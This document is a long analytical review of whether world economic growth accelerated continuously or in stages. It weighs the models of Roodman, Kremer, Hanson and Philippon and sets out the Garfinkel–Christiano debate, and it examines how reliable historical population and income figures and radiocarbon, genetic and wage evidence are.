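| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% a year |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.073% |
| 1–1500 CE | 0.083% |

The growth rate rose about fifteenfold around 5000 BCE and then barely changed for 6,500 years. Typical output was nearly twelve times as large in the last period as in the one before it. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen almost fourfold between those two periods, but it rose by only about an eighth.

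On these figures, steady growth in the farming era fits better than a hyperbola. But growth was 0.04% a year in the first millennium CE and then averaged about 0.17% from 1000 to 1500, so the hyperbola could fit worse only because the first millennium happened to be slow. The comparison also depends on figures for 5000 BCE and 1 CE that may be badly wrong.

Garfinkel found the same pattern by repeatedly refitting his population equation, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, this result again did not appear until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

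### Garfinkel's single transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel contrasts two accounts of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, the same process drove growth from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and growth accelerated throughout. In the second, which he calls a phase transition, a barrier fell, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback began around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the surviving data are too poor to favour the first account. That alone is no reason to believe the second, so he added a long comment on why it is plausible.

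Part of Garfinkel's case is that most prominent economic historians describe a phase transition. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth inventing in England but not elsewhere. Once they existed, improving them became profitable, and growth began to sustain itself. In the discussion, Garfinkel admits that historians' evidence is also far from great and that their accounts conflict.

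He also points out that Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. This is surprising if the number of people drives invention. Christiano replied that a model like Roodman's has random variation of around 500 years at that stage of history, so a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China needs no special explanation. He thought China would probably have industrialized soon after Europe, since its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century.

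Garfinkel answered that American crops such as maize and potatoes had let Chinese farmers use poorer land. He cited estimates that income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and that the industrial sector shrank by half. Christiano accepted that this growth looked like a temporary surge, but he expected China to innovate rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years. China's experience therefore weakens one piece of evidence for acceleration, but it does not rule out a hyperbolic growth curve with a lot of noise.

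Garfinkel also points to modern differences between countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and population size does not explain the gap. Bad institutions can suppress growth for decades, and growth can rise suddenly when they are removed. Every country may have faced such barriers before the Industrial Revolution.

He also thinks that growth had different sources in the two eras. As he recalls from a history of the Chinese economy, growth in China between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, newly cleared or drained land, and better use of existing resources, and much less from improved machines. Energy also limited growth until coal removed that constraint. Before then, people could eat plants, feed them to animals or burn them, but they could not store or transport the power of wind and water.

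Christiano objected that fossil fuels arrived too late to explain the first acceleration, and Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. In Garfinkel's account, trade and new crops raised growth between 1500 and 1800, and industry then kept it from falling back. If so, growth had already accelerated considerably before the supposed tipping point, and Christiano said this earlier acceleration was mostly what he wanted to understand and forecast.

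He also argued that the many differences between farming and industrial economies make a sudden change less likely. If education, finance, energy, transport and attitudes to commerce all affect growth, and each changes at its own time, growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that these things did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that historians see causal links between many of them. This is a reasonable answer if the links are strong, but Garfinkel concedes that the historians' explanations are never entirely satisfying.

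Christiano finds the shift from hunting to farming easier to accept as a distinct stage. Total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow. If farm output grows faster than foraging, growth in the total speeds up once farming supplies a large share. No comparably simple division explains the acceleration since 1500.

### Productivity that rises by constant amounts

Hanson's stages each have a constant percentage growth rate. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, rejects this for total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. He compares two equations:

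exponential: A(t+n) = A(t)·e^(gn)

additive: A(t+n) = A(t) + b·n

A is productivity, n is a number of years, g is a constant growth rate and b is a constant amount added each year. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled. The additive equation predicts this slowdown, which puzzles economists who expect exponential growth.

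To test the equations, Philippon estimates the recent trend for each year from past data, projects it ten or twenty years ahead and compares the forecast with what happened. For the United States since 1947, the typical ten-year error is 4.7% of average productivity with the additive equation and 6.4% with the exponential one. At twenty years the errors are 6.9% and 11.2%. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive equation's forecasts were more accurate by a margin as large as the actual ten-year margin in about 2% of these histories, and in about 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

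He repeated the exercise for 23 countries, mostly in Europe but also Japan, Chile and Mexico. The additive equation gave smaller errors for every country. Productivity also rose along nearly straight lines in South Korea and Taiwan, even while they were quickly catching up with richer countries.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the two models more formally. They let the trend drift over time in both models and measure how much probability each assigned to the productivity level observed ten years later. They start with 90% confidence in the exponential model in 1890 and end with almost complete confidence in the additive one by 2022. The data are inconclusive until about 1960, because productivity began to rise faster in the 1930s, which made growth look exponential for a time. The result holds when the exponential model is allowed two changes in its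 growth rate and the additive model only one change in its yearly increase.

The additive model also does better in most of the 23 countries since 1950. The text describes Ireland as the notable exception, but in the table of forecast errors, the country where the additive model does worse is Greece. The evidence for China is ambiguous. Jones and colleagues add that they cannot reject every model in which productivity accelerates more weakly than an exponential.

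The additive equation produces stages only if the amount added each year occasionally jumps. Philippon finds jumps around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table gives his estimates of this amount, with productivity in 1930 set at 1, and the growth rates they imply.

| Period | Rise per year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550–1650 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
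| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2019 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

In this account, growth jumps and then fades, and each jump is larger than the last. Garfinkel mentions a similar story, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough restarts it.

The early jumps have much weaker support than the forecasting results. A formal test finds the American break, at about 1933. Philippon has no measure of productivity for earlier centuries, so he estimates it from British output per person, using what he calls heroic assumptions about working hours and capital. Jones and colleagues cite the breaks of 1650 and 1830 without testing them. The jump in 1930 is also partly an artefact, because Philippon switches from British to American data in that year. The yearly rise becomes nine times as large in his combined series, but only about three and a half times as large in the American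 estimates of Jones and colleagues.

These findings concern productivity, not total output, which also depends on population and capital. Additive productivity growth is compatible with hyperbolic output growth in the past. In Kremer's model with φ set to zero, each person adds a fixed amount to technology each year, so technology grows additively if the population is constant. When extra output still led to extra people, the yearly addition to technology would have risen with population, and output would have grown hyperbolically. *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* also uses a research model with zero population growth to argue that regular growth need not be exponential.

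Philippon interprets his results as suggesting that φ is zero. But research effort has grown substantially since the 1930s, and if φ were zero, the yearly rise in productivity should have grown too. A constant rise despite growing effort implies that φ is below zero, as Bloom and colleagues found, which makes hyperbolic growth in the modern era harder to sustain.

### Parameters and prior beliefs

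A model with more stages can change its growth rate at more points, so it should fit better even if the stages aren't real. Christiano raised this objection to a series of three exponentials, which has to specify several growth rates and the dates when they change. Even someone who thinks stages in general are as likely as continuous acceleration must divide that probability among all the possible rates and dates. Any particular set of stages therefore starts with a low probability and needs to fit the data well to become likely.

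The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, similarly penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 4 for Hanson's 54 points. His models have about five more parameters than a simple hyperbola, which adds about 20 to their score. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% lowers the score by roughly 185. The true gain is smaller because the errors are not independent. Hanson's data fluctuate around his curve in waves of 500 to 1,500 years. Still, the penalty for extra parameters would not reverse his result against a smooth hyperbola.

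It also doesn't give Roodman's model an obvious advantage over a single-step model, which has the same number of parameters, four (two growth rates, the date of the step and a typical size for the shocks). The single-step model fits poorly after 1500, because it has only one slow rate and one fast rate. In Roodman's series, growth passed through several intermediate rates between 1820 and 1950 as it rose from 0.31% a year to 4.6%.

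Christiano considers this gradual rise strong evidence for continuous acceleration, because it comes from the period with the best data. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially when it spreads unevenly between countries. Crops from the Americas may have given growth a one-off boost, and the figures remain rough. Even in the 1970s, estimates of how many people then lived in China differed by up to 15%. But errors of that size are far too small to create a fifteenfold rise in growth. Garfinkel's point about the shape of the transition is stronger, but a model that allows the transition to take any shape between 1500 and 1950 predicts very little about those centuries.

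Both men also rely on beliefs they held before looking at the figures. Christiano finds one continuous process simpler, and suspects that people take stages seriously mainly because they have heard of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Garfinkel gives historians' accounts at least as much weight as simplicity, and doubts that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. He holds this view tentatively and considers the two explanations at least comparably plausible.

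Another participant noted that these beliefs also affect how much the long farming era should count. It matters more to someone who expects growth to accelerate after a certain number of years than to someone who, like Christiano, expects it to accelerate after a certain number of doublings of output.

### Noise and break dates

Random variation can make continuous growth look like separate stages. Christiano fitted curves to simulated histories with continuous, noisy growth and found that two unrelated curves, joined at a suitable date, often fitted them well. A researcher who picks the date after seeing the data can therefore find a break where none exists.

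He thought this might explain the regional population histories that Garfinkel had collected from dated archaeological remains. Many show a burst of growth, but in different millennia. Garfinkel noted that the original studies often link the burst to the start of intensive farming in the region. He conceded that researchers may have identified intensive farming partly from the burst itself, in which case the link proves nothing. Dating the start of intensive farming from independent evidence, such as tools or crop remains, would be a much better test.

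The economic historian Anton Howes described how apparent stages could arise from many small changes. Each invention or reform gives a boost that eventually runs out, as when every suitable farm has a tractor. Growth looks steady when the boosts come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. A boost's effect on total output also depends on the size of the sector it improves. A remarkable advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Growth in total output could therefore speed up as manufacturing became a larger part of the economy, even if inventors had not become more productive.

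### The missing statistical test

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that these disputes can't be settled without an explicit model of randomness. Any curve fits the data if output is said to equal the curve plus an error that can be anything. The claim is testable only if it also specifies how large the errors tend to be and whether one error helps predict the next.

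Garfinkel pointed out that a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a positive scale effect in Kremer's regressions, so a positive estimate shows only that growth increased. Roodman defended the regressions by replying that Kremer also checked whether his errors were independent, and that fitting the wrong curve usually leaves long runs of errors in the same direction. This is right in principle, but the errors in Kremer's weighted regression do come in such runs, as do those in Roodman's own model, so the check does little to favor a hyperbola over a single jump in the growth rate.

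Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. But he wants a simple equation that produces them from the state of the economy. As a starting point, Hanson suggests that a new stage might become possible only above a certain size, density or level of technology, or that the chance of discovering one might rise with the size of the economy. Growth would then come in steps, but scale would still determine when they occur. Such a model would also avoid Roodman's objection that a sum of exponentials contains every future revolution from the start.

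Nobody appears to have formally compared a stage model with Roodman's hyperbola on the same output data since he called for such a test in 2020. The closest work is the test by Jones and colleagues, which allows for breaks and random shocks but covers only productivity and does not include a hyperbola. A comparison for world output would have to include shocks with lasting effects in both models, treat the break dates as unknown, and allow for larger measurement errors in earlier data. Even then the answer might be unclear. Roodman doubts that elaborate mathematics tells us more than verbal argument when the data are this bad.

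## How reliable the historical figures are

For the centuries before 1500, every model so far depends on a few tables of world population, most of which derive from one 1978 atlas. The income figures for those centuries are mostly assumptions. Evidence from outside the tables, from radiocarbon dates, genes, censuses and wage records, shows surges, plateaus and collapses in particular places, but it can't yet establish how the world's growth rate changed between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

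### Where the population figures come from

The figures for the period before 10,000 BCE come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who published them in *Scientific American* in 1960. He put the number of humans, including earlier species of the genus *Homo*, at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He got these figures by multiplying the inhabited area by a guess at its population density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre gives about a million.

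Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, concludes that Deevey's figures accelerate by construction, because Deevey assumed that both the inhabited area and the population density kept rising. Those assumptions guarantee only that population grows. The percentage growth rate rises, from 0.0003% a year before 300,000 BCE to 0.0004% after it, because of the particular areas, densities and dates Deevey chose. But he had little evidence for those choices, so Birchenall is right that the acceleration isn't a finding. Density may well have fallen as people spread, since modern hunter-gatherers live less densely in temperate regions than in tropical ones. Deevey himself later called his treatment "not very professional".

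Newer estimates for this period are no more reliable. Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked the calculation and found that Weiss's inputs, 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre, give 9.65 million. Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error.

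Most series rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for figures from 10,000 BCE onwards. McEvedy and Jones estimated the population of each part of the world and joked that they hadn't often pulled the figures out of the sky. Newberry's survey of the available datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reports that they based their estimates for the time before farming partly on the density of present-day gorillas. For later centuries, they relied heavily on estimates that were already decades old, especially those Josiah Russell published in 1948.

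The population figures for the earliest farming period have the weakest support. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, all of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same seven estimates for that period, so the paragraph is the source of his population data for about four-fifths of the 12,000 years in his preferred sample.

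The later figures are not much more reliable. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane judges that the atlas's numbers before 1500 are "little more than guesses" for most countries. He adds that anyone who relies on the atlas misses the better estimates researchers have made since 1978.

McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. This weakens Kremer's argument that errors in the data make the link between population and growth harder to find. His argument holds only if the errors are random. If McEvedy and Jones based their estimates on assumptions about how economies develop, their errors could create the link.

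### Why the tables agree

Tables of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman. They were mostly copied from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. Some researchers who fit hyperbolas nevertheless treat it as a sign of accuracy.

Two other series in this literature are HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on, and a widely cited table from the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci's history of world population. The table below shows the sources of each series' early figures.

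| Series | Source of the early figures |
|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then McEvedy and Jones |
| De Long | Kremer |
| Maddison | mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500, with higher figures for Asia in 1 CE |
| HYDE | almost identical to McEvedy and Jones until the mid-twentieth century |
| Livi-Bacci | Jean-Noël Biraben, a French demographer |

Roodman combines figures from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison, while Hanson uses De Long's series after 10,000 BCE. So when Roodman fits his model to both De Long's series and his own, he is testing different assumptions about income on nearly the same population figures.

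The series outside this family also have problems. Biraben said he lacked the means and time to search for new data, so he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them in light of the country's history, and extended the curve into the past. The economist Colin Clark published another set of estimates in 1967, which the demographer John Durand later graded from A to D. Durand gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth and had no data for that time and place. Of the estimates for dates before 1750, only those for China got better than a C. A researcher who measures growth from such figures is partly measuring Clark's assumptions. Newberry adds that politics may have influenced some estimates, through worries about overpopulation or the idea that some lands were empty before Europeans conquered them.

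In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, De Long notes that he could have chosen almost any authority as his source because the long-run estimates he had found were close together, but he warns that this doesn't make them correct. The one exception he found was by the agricultural scientist Kenneth Blaxter, whose population estimate for about 5000 BCE was some eight times as large as the others.

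HYDE's compilers publish margins of error that are much wider than the differences between most tables' estimates. The margins are 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000. The compilers don't say how likely the true figure is to fall within them, and the 100% margin, taken literally, includes a population of zero. The margins are best read as a rough ranking of the dates by reliability. Estimates for small, well-studied places suggest that they aren't too wide. For example, estimates of Australia's population in 1788, when European settlement began, range from 300,000 to 1.5 million.

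The figures are also suspiciously smooth. Birchenall observes that in the atlas and in Kremer's table, world population falls only once, after the Black Death. Archaeological and genetic evidence suggests that it fluctuated a good deal. Leaving out these fluctuations makes any simple curve, whether hyperbolic or exponential, appear to fit history better than it does.

### How researchers assign incomes to the ancient world

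Researchers calculate historical output by multiplying population by income per person. Nearly all later work relies on Maddison's estimates of income per person for 1 CE, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. Many of these are assumptions. In an earlier version of the estimates, for example, he assumed that between 1500 and 1820 income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, and grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

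Roodman starts from Maddison's figures, with some revisions for Western Europe. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he uses $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence. He fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that, between any two anchor dates, each doubling of population raised income by the same percentage. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, income goes from $400 to $467 while population grows 42-fold, so each doubling adds about 3% to income. Between 1000 and 1500, each doubling would add about 56%, because Maddison's figures rise much faster in those centuries.

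Before 1 CE, then, the series for world output is essentially the population table in other units, with no separate evidence about the economy. The rule can also go wrong over short periods. When the Black Death cut the population, the survivors had more land each, and historians think European incomes rose. In Roodman's world series, income per person instead falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell. His separate series for France, which is based on records of wages and prices, rises by 26% over the same century. Roodman acknowledges that his interpolation may understate such effects.

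De Long used a bolder method, estimating early incomes from population growth because "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air." Well-fed farming populations can grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers did in the Americas, yet world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. He infers that most people had barely enough to live on. He found that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He then applied this relationship to earlier population growth rates to estimate incomes in those periods.

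Roodman has several objections to De Long's method. The relationship between income and population growth comes from the period when the world was escaping the Malthusian economy, but De Long applies it to the period when Malthusian forces were strongest. Some of the data behind it, for years such as 1800, 1850 and 1875, were themselves filled in. De Long also matched income to population growth over periods of very different lengths: the next 50 years for 1800, but only the next five for 1960. He averaged neighbouring growth rates without weighting them by the length of each period, so the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE count as much as the two centuries before them.

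The method also did poorly at predicting figures that Maddison published later:

| Year | De Long's method | Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | $512 | $566 |

De Long's income estimates rise in the first thousand years and then barely grow, while Maddison's fall slightly and then rise. This comparison is a weak test of De Long's estimates, because Maddison's are also uncertain. A more basic problem is that De Long derives income from population growth. If the population table wrongly shows growth speeding up, his income estimates speed up too, and the error enters total output twice, through both population and income.

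Skeletons are an independent check on the general level of income, since badly fed children grow up short. De Long cites research in which men in farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both before farming and today. Heights show no consistent trend between the start of farming and industrialization. Disease also stunts growth, so height is only a rough guide to income, but the evidence supports the view that living standards stayed low throughout that period. If they did, errors in estimates of ancient income matter much less than errors in estimates of ancient population.

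### How much depends on the population in 1 CE

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano said that the case for early acceleration depends on the population figure for 1 CE. He noted that an error by a factor of 1.5 could remove the acceleration, and that the real error could easily be larger.

The table tests this with Roodman's population figures: 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. It changes only the middle figure. The last column gives the scale effect, B, that the two growth rates imply.

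| Population in 1 CE | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth, 1 CE to 1500 | Change in the growth rate | Implied B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 million (divided by 1.5) | 0.033% a year | 0.091% a year | 2.7 times as fast | 0.43 |
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% | 1.7 times as fast | 0.23 |
| 252 million (multiplied by 1.5) | 0.041% | 0.037% | 11% slower | −0.05 |

With the low figure, B is not far below Roodman's estimate for world output, but with the high one, growth slows slightly and the scale effect disappears. Both figures are well inside HYDE's margin of error. The two growth rates are equal if the population in 1 CE was about 237 million, only 41% above Roodman's figure. Some published estimates exceed 237 million. A 1999 United Nations table gives 300 million people at the start of the era and 500 million in 1500, which implies growth of only 0.034% a year. Newberry could not find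 the source of the UN's early figures, so they are no more trustworthy than the atlas, but they show that the acceleration depends on which guess one uses.

The figure for 1 CE matters so much because raising it increases the growth rate calculated for the earlier period and lowers the rate for the later one. The figure for 10,000 BCE affects only the earlier period, which is 10,000 years long. To make the two growth rates equal by changing that figure alone, we would have to divide it by 14, which would leave fewer than 300,000 people in the world.

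Christiano used a similar calculation to argue that growth must have sped up before 1700. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700 and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown 13,000-fold in that earlier period. Nobody thinks the early figures are wrong by that much. But he conceded that if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much easier to believe.

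The growth rates within the earlier period are just as unreliable. By the usual estimates, population grew by only 0.004% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year over the next 5,000 years. This increase strongly influences regressions that start in 10,000 BCE. But if Blaxter was right that some 40 million people lived in 5000 BCE, about eight times the usual estimate, the first rate rises to 0.046% and the second falls to 0.029%, so growth slowed between the two periods instead of accelerating sixteenfold.

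Even if the tables are accurate, the result depends on when the data end. Birchenall fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1 million BCE to 200 BCE and could not reject it. Extended forward, that curve reaches today's population around the year 1000. He then fitted the data up to 1500 and found no hyperbolic growth; that fit projects a world population below 1 billion in 2000. He concludes that the evidence for a hyperbola comes from recent growth, not from a long-standing trend.

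### Radiocarbon dates as a population count

Archaeologists can estimate past population without these tables. People leave behind charcoal, bones, seeds and other organic waste, which laboratories can date by measuring how much of its radioactive carbon has decayed. More people should leave more waste, so archaeologists convert each measurement into a range of likely calendar dates, add up the ranges from many sites, and use the height of the resulting curve as a rough measure of population. *p3k14c a synthetic global database* (2022) contains about 180,000 radiocarbon dates.

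Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe and foraging societies in North America at the same time both grew by about 0.04% a year. This radiocarbon-based estimate is close to the average rate in the population tables for the whole period between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

They agree less on the pattern. With a B of 0.55, a 42-fold rise in population should have made growth about eight times as fast, so if growth was steady at 0.04%, it wasn't hyperbolic in these millennia. But the finding also fits poorly with Hanson's stages, because the foragers grew more than a hundred times faster than his hunting economy without adopting farming. They may have been filling land that became more habitable after the last ice age. Zahid and colleagues think that climate or human biology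 probably limited long-run growth everywhere, however people got their food.

Other radiocarbon studies show more change in population size. *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (Freeman, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes growth that looks roughly exponential over thousands of years because people keep finding ways to produce more food. The gains from these innovations eventually run out, and populations often become vulnerable to large declines. Radiocarbon counts from central Texas and its coast similarly suggest that hunter-gatherer populations there grew in waves, with long plateaus in between.

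Many regions seem to have had a population boom and then a bust after farming arrived. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, set out to measure how common this was worldwide, since nobody knows whether early farming caused the busts. In many of the regional graphs that Garfinkel collected, population also levels off or falls after the burst of growth. Averaged over a few thousand years, population in these bursts grew about as fast as the tables show for 1 to 1500 CE. If Garfinkel is right, growth at that rate was not new in the later period, at least in those regions.

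None of this gives a reliable world total, because the counts have several biases:

- Old deposits decay or wash away. If 0.01% of them disappear each year, a population that never changed will appear to grow by 0.01% a year. If recent deposits disappear faster than old ones, the growth will even appear to accelerate. Researchers correct for such losses, but they have to assume how fast deposits vanish.
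- Archaeologists choose what to date. They may take many samples from the first farming villages in a region and few from later towns, where coins and pottery already provide dates.
- Converting radiocarbon measurements to calendar years introduces bumps that have nothing to do with population, and small samples leave gaps that look like collapses.
- Waste rises less than proportionally with population. If it rises with the 0.8 power, for example, a doubling of dated material means that population grew 2.4-fold. This affects the estimated size of B but can't turn steady growth into acceleration.

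The method also misses most short-term rises and falls in population, because the counts track the average over centuries. This is why growth rates from archaeology are far below those that anthropologists have recorded among living hunter-gatherers. It also means that a finding of steady growth at 0.04% may hide large swings.

Christiano doubts that the counts can measure changes in growth at the times that matter, when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Garfinkel trusts them somewhat more than the population tables, but he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that they are almost useless for choosing between the two accounts. He relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis. In 2020 he announced that Alex Lintz was analysing the datasets far more rigorously, but Lintz does not appear to have published the results.

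### Population estimates from genes

Living people's DNA also contains information about how many ancestors they had. Mutations continually add new variants to a population, while others vanish by chance when their carriers leave no descendants. Chance removes variants faster in a small population. In a simple model that Birchenall sets out, diversity settles at

H = 2μN / (1 + 2μN)

where H is the probability that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, μ is the mutation rate per generation and N is the effective population size. N is the size of an idealized population, with random mating and constant numbers, that would have the same diversity as the real one.

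Effective population size can be much smaller than the actual number of people, because it depends most on the periods when the population was smallest. If a population numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one, its average size is about 90,000, but its effective size is only about 9,200. Diversity also recovers slowly after such a collapse. A group may therefore be diverse because it was large or because it has gone longer without a collapse, and geneticists can't fully separate the two. Both are possible explanations for why genetic diversity is higher in Africa than elsewhere. Migration between regions complicates the estimates further.

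Geneticists estimate when a population expanded by dating when many different mutations arose. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain reported in 2011 that population growth was five times faster after the invention of agriculture than in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. This seems to contradict Zahid's radiocarbon result. Both could be right if farming set off a burst of growth and later declines partly cancelled it, since a long-run average would hide the burst. Newberry considers the genetic method too imprecise for questions about world population over thousands of years. Even if growth did jump fivefold when farming arrived, that would fit a stage model and a very noisy hyperbola equally well.

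### Censuses, wages and output

China has the best early population records. Its dynasties counted households and people to tax them and call them up for labour. The Han dynasty counted nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, and the Ming dynasty counted about 60 million in 1393. Between those dates, the counts rose and fell enormously as dynasties flourished and collapsed. The counts also partly measure the strength of the government, because officials lost track of people during wars and families hid from the tax collector. The territory covered by the counts changed as well.

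Christiano considers the Chinese series the only one in Garfinkel's collection that might be informative by itself. He thinks it is compatible with continuous acceleration, given a reasonable amount of noise. That may be true, but with so much noise the series is also compatible with most other patterns. At a growth rate of 0.05% a year, a collapse that halves the population cancels about 1,400 years of growth. A researcher would need many cycles of growth and collapse to detect a gradual rise in the underlying rate, and China's recorded history contains only a few.

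European wage and price records begin later but are much more detailed. Roodman's French series draws on sources such as building accounts from Chartres Cathedral. In 2011 dollars, French income per person was $1,469 in 1300, $1,853 in 1400, $1,661 in 1600 and $1,867 in 1820. Income in 1820 was almost the same as in 1400, but it rose by 65% over the next fifty years.

In a Malthusian economy, better technology mostly increases the population, so incomes can stay flat while technology improves. Wages can also rise because a plague has made workers scarce, and researchers have to separate that effect from the effect of better technology, which raises wages at any given population. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson do this for England between 1250 and 1870 in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025). They estimate how much wages respond to population and treat lasting wage changes that population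 doesn't explain as changes in productivity.

The estimates for England show no productivity growth before 1600. Productivity then grew by about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and by about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. These dates resemble the breaks that Philippon placed around 1650 and 1830, though both results come largely from the same country and period. English growth seems to have started well before steam power and sped up with industrialization, which supports Garfinkel's picture of a transition that lasted several centuries. The 350 years without growth before 1600 are hard to reconcile with a smooth hyperbola, in which growth should already have been rising.

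England had only about 1% of the world's people, so world output could have risen smoothly while England's stood still. Wage records also cover some workers, especially builders, better than others, and give little information about how many days a year people worked. If English families worked more days after 1600, their output could have grown even with the same daily wage and technology. These records can be used to date England's modern acceleration fairly well, but they start too late to show whether the world's growth rate was already rising before 1250.

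### What better figures could change

The errors in the tables are large, but growth today is so much faster than it was before 1500 that no plausible correction could remove the difference. In Roodman's series, output grew by an average of 0.045% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1500. If the estimate for 10,000 BCE is ten times too high or too low, correcting it changes that average to 0.065% or 0.025%. Since 1950, output has grown by an average of 3.8% a year.

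The later part of the acceleration is also secure. If output had grown at a constant rate from its 1500 figure to its 2019 figure, output in 1820 would have been almost twelve times Roodman's figure, and the average person in 1820 would have been richer than the average person in 2010. The acceleration just after 1500 has somewhat weaker support. Growth from 1500 to 1820 would be no faster than growth from 1 CE to 1500 if output in 1500 were about 80% higher than estimated. That is a larger error than HYDE's margin for population at that date, which is around 30%.

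Before 1500, a 41% change in one figure is enough to turn accelerating growth into steady growth. The reliable figures are compatible with both a hyperbola and a single transition, so better data could still support either account. The poor quality of the existing data weakens the evidence for a long hyperbola and the evidence for steady growth in the farming era equally.

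## Comparisons between isolated societies

Even perfect world population figures would describe only one history, in which population, technology, trade and farmland all grew together. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, points out that in a Malthusian economy, population rises to match technology wherever the technology comes from. World population would therefore have grown with technology even if the extra people had contributed no ideas.

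Societies that had no contact with each other allow a different test, because they developed independently. If more people produce more ideas, the societies that began with more people should have ended up with better technology.

### Five regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer treats the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all five regions began with similar technology and the same population density, so the larger ones had more people. The larger regions should then have improved their technology faster and become more densely populated by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

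| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but they lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

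Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in order of land area, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These are the odds of getting that order at random, so they are evidence only against pure chance. Any other advantage of a large landmass would produce the same ranking.

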